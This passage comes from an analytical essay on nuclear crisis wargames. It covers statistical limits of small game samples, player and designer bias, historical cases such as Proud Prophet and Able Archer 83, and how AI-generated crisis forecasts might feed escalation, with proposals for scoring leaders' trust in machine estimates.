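| 58 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 20 games, dividing 3 by the number of games gives nearly the same answer. The second row applies to the roughly 58 teams without an exploit in Schneider and colleagues' experiment. None of these teams used nuclear weapons, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 5 per cent.

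Even 299 quiet games would not be very reassuring. At a rate of 1 per cent per crisis, the chance of at least one nuclear war in ten crises is almost 10 per cent. The calculation also accounts only for chance, and it applies only to these players, this story and this deadline. If the organisers cut the time from 21 minutes to 11, they have to start counting games again.

### Players, stakes and an urge to act

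Critics of wargames usually object first that the players are rarely the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Reddie and Goldblum recruited their players partly through a Berkeley laboratory and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They checked whether people who had worked in national security or knew about nuclear issues played differently. The differences were negligible in whether anyone in a game used nuclear weapons. But each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that someone used a high-yield weapon by about 40 per cent, while players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues were, if anything, less likely to use nuclear weapons first. With this many comparisons, one or two of the differences may well be due to chance.

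That is encouraging for anyone who has to recruit students, but people with a national security background still lack the experience of cabinet-level leaders. The best-known game with real leaders offers little reassurance, because it ended in all-out nuclear war. In that game, a secret Pentagon exercise in 1983 called Proud Prophet, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins, according to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*.

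Nothing real is at stake for the players, either. Advocates reply that players' choices at least have consequences within the game, unlike answers to a questionnaire, and Rautenbach cites scholars who believe this makes behaviour in games closer to real behaviour. Reddie and Goldblum are among the few who have used both methods to study the same question, whether adding special-purpose nuclear weapons, mainly precise ones with a low yield, makes nuclear use more likely. Their survey respondents advised a leader about a rival's new military base, a cyberattack by an unknown party and a nuclear threat. The extra weapons had a statistically significant effect in the survey. In the games, they raised the odds of nuclear use by only 2 per cent, which could easily be chance.

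The game and the survey may not disagree, because the game's margin of error runs from odds about a third lower to odds more than half higher. If they do disagree, there is no real nuclear war to check them against, so the claim that games are more realistic rests on argument. Organisers can raise the stakes a little by having players defend their decision to a superior afterwards. In an experiment, both versions of a scenario lack real stakes to the same degree, but real fear might still change how people react to a deadline or a confidence score.

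People who join a crisis game also expect to do something in it, and this bias towards action is worst in the final round, when nobody can retaliate. Reddie and Goldblum's players knew that the game had five rounds. When the final round is excluded, the share of games with nuclear use falls from about 73 to 61 per cent among those that had only high-yield weapons. The estimated effect of adding other weapons grows from 2 to 24 per cent, though it is still not statistically significant. Escalation in the last round may therefore have hidden part of that effect. Organisers can keep the final move secret. They can also let players request images and make calls, so that teams that choose to wait still have something to do.

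### Designers, secrets and stand-in rivals

Designers can build their beliefs into a game without any dishonesty. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how two divisions of RAND each built a political-military game in the 1950s. One division thought that quantitative methods could predict international politics, while the other saw politics as an art that depends on intuition and judgement. Each division's game reflected its own view, so RAND could hardly have used the games to find out which view was right.

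*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, proposes that an independent board review everything from the objectives to the analysis. As a further safeguard, the sponsor may play the adversary but not its own side, and may not act as umpire. The report also advises organisers to keep the game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, to spare the sponsor discomfort, without letting those preconceptions drive it. That is hard for organisers whose next contract depends on the sponsor. A stronger safeguard is to have two designers who expect opposite results each write a version of the scenario, and to assign half of the teams to each version. This requires no extra teams for the main comparisons. If the short deadline makes teams more aggressive in both versions, critics can't easily attribute the result to the scenario's author.

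Secrecy is harder to get around, because a designer has to guess what a classified system does, and even a correct guess may be out of date within months. Designers should therefore test a property, such as a false-alarm rate, a confidence score or a five-minute saving, instead of a specific product. These properties mean the same thing whichever company built the software, and officials with access to the real system can later compare its figures with those in the game. People's familiarity with AI also changes, and no designer can hold that constant, so organisers should repeat an old scenario unchanged every year or two to see whether its results still hold.

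The most serious objection to drawing conclusions about crisis stability from these games is that Americans usually play the Russians and the Chinese. An American assessment published by the National Security Archive admitted that it implicitly assumed Soviet assessments resembled American ones, and added, "We do not know what would convince them" that a US strike was imminent. China has had the same problem. *The wargaming signalling paradox* (Ruzic, 2026) cites Chinese military sources that acknowledged as late as 2017 that their games had simulated adversaries fighting by Chinese methods.

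A game in which compatriots play both sides can still give a useful warning. In Proud Prophet, two teams of Americans could explain themselves over a hotline, and neither believed the other. According to War Room, the game's after-action report noted that signals which one side thinks clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". Real rivals have less in common than two teams of Pentagon staff, though they also have diplomats who have known each other for years. Organisers can test how much a shared background matters by describing State A's moves to groups in two countries and asking each what State A intends. They should also ask players about hidden assumptions. The crisis wargame questionnaire in Hoover Institution's *Group 1 Questions (NC3 Access/Vulnerabilities)* raises the possibility that players had one real country in mind. A player thinking of Russia may interpret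 the same moves differently from one thinking of Pakistan.

### What the famous games prove

ARI bases much of its case for wargaming on the US Navy's games between the world wars. In its account, officers learned from these games that aircraft carriers could operate independently of the battleships, and this helped the navy at Midway in 1942, when three American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet and sank four carriers while losing one. ARI also credits the games with steering the navy away from the "through ticket", an unworkable early plan for the Pacific. Its claim that players foresaw nearly every aspect of the war with Japan paraphrases a later remark by Admiral Nimitz.

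The claim about the "through ticket" is the most believable, because games are good at showing that a plan can fail. Midway is weaker evidence, because American codebreakers had told Nimitz where the Japanese were going, and the Japanese navy had gamed the operation too. Nimitz was himself a graduate of the Naval War College, and his remark made an exception for the kamikaze attacks. Officers who had played the Japanese side for twenty years had not anticipated those attacks, though a Japanese player might have.

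Proud Prophet is the standard example of a nuclear crisis wargame. Thomas Schelling proposed it and directed the umpires, and several hundred people took part. It began with a biological attack on Bonn, and NATO needed four days to establish who was responsible. After a Soviet invasion and chemical attacks on air bases, the American side fired low-yield nuclear artillery shells to stop a breakthrough, and the Soviet side replied in kind. Both sides then escalated to larger weapons and military targets near cities, and finally to general nuclear war, which killed half a billion people in the game.

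Rautenbach writes that the game contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The evidence for this is thin. The Pentagon heavily redacted the after-action report, and the released version lacks the findings and their real-world implications. War Room relies mainly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Phillip Karber, who helped to create it, and a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. According to Bracken, the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and General John Vessey discarded several ideas at once, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. Both men may well have changed their minds, but discarding an idea in a game doesn't change a war plan. In 1982, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, launching under attack had become virtually automatic in the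 plans, whatever the presidential guidance said.

President Reagan had other reasons to fear nuclear war. His national security adviser had arranged for him to learn about the war plan in 1982 because his aides thought he knew too little about it. A historian who has spent twenty years working through the official records writes in War on the Rocks that Reagan loathed nuclear weapons and wanted to abolish them. Beth Fischer attributes the change in his Soviet policy to a series of shocks in late 1983, including the Soviet reaction to a NATO exercise. *Reagan's Plan*, a review from the Hoover Institution, questions whether he changed his mind at all and suggests that he followed a single strategy throughout. Showing that Proud Prophet made a difference would require a dated change in the plans and a document that traces that change to the game.

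The Soviet team in the game consisted of Americans, working from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. That team answered limited nuclear strikes with massive retaliation instead of accepting a ceasefire, which showed that some Americans expected a ceasefire and others didn't. This doesn't establish War Room's inference that the American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine.

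All these stories also reached the textbooks because they are good stories. Suppose a navy plays 300 games with different plots, and each has a 1 per cent chance of resembling the next war by luck. The probability that at least one of them does is 95 per cent, and someone will remember it. To judge whether games give good warnings, a historian also needs to examine the games that were forgotten.

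| | Officials acted on the game | Officials did not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast proved right | The interwar naval games, as ARI tells it | The Sigma games on Vietnam |
| Forecast proved wrong | Possibly Russia's planning for Ukraine | Nobody retells these |

The Sigma games, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967, predicted that bombing campaigns in Vietnam would lead to a costly quagmire, but according to War on the Rocks there is little evidence that they changed any key decision. The Russian entry is a conjecture by Ruzic, who infers from Russia's failure in 2022 that its planners relied on games that left out Ukrainian resistance and Western unity. He contrasts these with Western games that correctly predicted no quick Russian victory, but their results appeared after the invasion began, when it was easier to know which forecasts to publish. Proud Prophet fits none of the four boxes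 because nobody has fought the war it describes.

### When the exercise is the danger

Games can also make a crisis worse. People who repeatedly play out nuclear war may come to see it as normal. Proud Prophet had the opposite effect on Weinberger and Vessey, if Bracken's account is right, and the effect may depend on whether players have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. A game that stops at the first nuclear explosion makes using the weapon look like a way to end the crisis. Organisers can measure changes in attitude by asking players, a week before the game and again a month after it, how acceptable a first strike would be.

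Invented data can also leak into live systems, as in the false warning of 1979. Eurasia Review recommends labelling every invented event so that the label survives summaries and exports, using training accounts that expire and cannot give real orders, and testing these barriers by trying to break them. Organisers might strip the label from a report, or send a simulated order towards a live system, and record how far the report or order gets and whether later tasks keep running after the first program stops. NATO held an exercise in October 2026 with about 8,000 participants and reported no breach caused by AI. For a five-person cabinet game, the cheapest precaution is to use a laptop with no network connection.

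The third harm is that a rival mistakes the exercise for the real thing. The usual example is Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in November 1983 in which NATO staffs practised the move to nuclear war. It was the last part of a larger series, and in its scenario Soviet troops had already crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. Moscow put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Soviet officials saw the exercise as a prelude to attack. Senior CIA officials dismissed the scare as propaganda for more than a year, while Reagan took it seriously.

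*The War Scare That Wasn't*, by Miles, makes the strongest case against a near miss in 1983, using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact. Accounts of a near miss rely heavily on RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise attack, but Miles found that it was little more than a research project at the time and far from operational. Yuri Andropov, later the Soviet leader, told the head of East German intelligence in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. In June 1983 he warned an American visitor about war through miscalculation. Miles argues that Western officials could sincerely believe they had escaped disaster, leave plenty of documents recording that belief, and still be wrong. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, opens with other famous Cold War scenes that probably never happened, such as Khrushchev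 banging his shoe at the United Nations.

The claim that Soviet forces took precautions is well supported, but the claim that Soviet leaders considered striking first is not, and Miles's evidence makes it unlikely. Separating these claims resolves part of the dispute. The exercise may have raised Moscow's estimate of the chance of an attack while leaving it far below the waiting rule's threshold. Designers can use Able Archer as an example of how an exercise looks from outside, but they shouldn't tell players that it nearly caused a nuclear war.

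A cabinet game in a seminar room involves no aircraft movements or coded messages, so a rival has little to misread until somebody publishes the results. Ruzic argues that publication can trap a government, because leaders who have announced confident plans lose face if they back down. His two cases don't test this well, and neither is a published wargame. One is an article by the Russian general Valery Gerasimov, which Ruzic himself says was a description and not a plan, and the other is a Chinese five-year plan.

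### Forecasts that confirm each other

A 2026 argument extends these worries to generative AI that produces crisis forecasts around the clock. On this account, repetition makes extreme outcomes seem ordinary, the software labels ambiguous acts as hostile, and each government's precautions confirm the other's forecast. In a hypothetical Taiwan crisis, an American system estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes. American forces disperse their aircraft, a Chinese system reports a 91 per cent chance of an American attack, China readies its missiles, and the American estimate rises to 95 per cent.

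The loop is real enough in principle. It is Schelling's reciprocal fear with software in the middle, and State A and State B went through a version of it with bombers and launchers. But it doesn't have to run away. Suppose that each side starts from a 10 per cent estimate of an attack and adds a fraction k of the other side's estimate, because frightened governments take precautions that look threatening. Both estimates settle at:

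p = 0.1 / (1 − k)

The outcome depends on k, which measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's fear. The estimates stop at 20 per cent if k is 0.5 and at 50 per cent if it is 0.8. They cross the 60 per cent threshold for a strike only when k exceeds about 0.83. The Taiwan story can't establish the value of k, because its author chose the percentages. Language models also helped to write the story, and the argument includes a warning that such models favour escalation. In a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic software reportedly worked against escalation by helping to show that activity at Pakistani bases was routine.

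An analytic game could measure k. The organisers tell half of State A's teams that State B puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, and tell the other half that State B puts it at 60 per cent. If the second group's own estimates are 20 percentage points higher on average, k is 0.5. Repeating the game with forecasts from software instead of analysts would test the new part of the argument, that AI strengthens this feedback.

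### A centre that keeps score

ARI's proposed crisis simulation centre would have four tasks: training and certifying specialists, digitising the archive of past games, setting rules for cooperation between the services, and establishing formal metrics for how well games work and prepare senior leaders for war involving AI. The archive is the best of these ideas, because a complete record of ordinary games is the only way to fix the selection problem. According to ARI's timeline, Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defense in the 2010s, already created an extensive game library, yet ARI says the archive is still patchy. A new centre would need the power to withhold money from games whose organisers don't hand in their scenario, rulings and data.

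Whether anyone can meet the call for metrics depends on what the metrics are supposed to measure. Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* suggests checking a game's predicted outcomes against real ones. That may work for a game about a river crossing, but not for one about a nuclear crisis. Measuring what players learn is more realistic, though still at an early stage. Combe finds no comprehensive approach to fitting wargames into a military curriculum, and describes a pilot programme at Marine Corps University that set out to assess both a prototype game and what students learned.

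If the ground truth varies between games, organisers can already score players' probability estimates. Each score is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, which counts as 1 for a real attack and 0 for a false alarm, so lower scores are better. Suppose that 35 per cent of alerts are real, as in the crisis with unusual activity. A minister who always believes the 84 per cent shown on the screen gets an average score of 0.47, while one who always says 35 per cent gets 0.23. A minister who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25, which is also better than believing the machine.

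The centre could test leaders this way before and after training, using a different scenario the second time so that they can't rely on remembering the answer. The score would measure whether they had become better at doubting a machine in a game, which is a much narrower claim than "preparedness for AI-enabled warfare". A department that confuses the two will end up training people to do well on the test. ARI also wants to put the centre inside the Office of the Secretary of War, which would make the largest customer for wargames responsible for grading them. An outside board with access to the archive, as the 2017 working group recommended for single games, would be a better judge.
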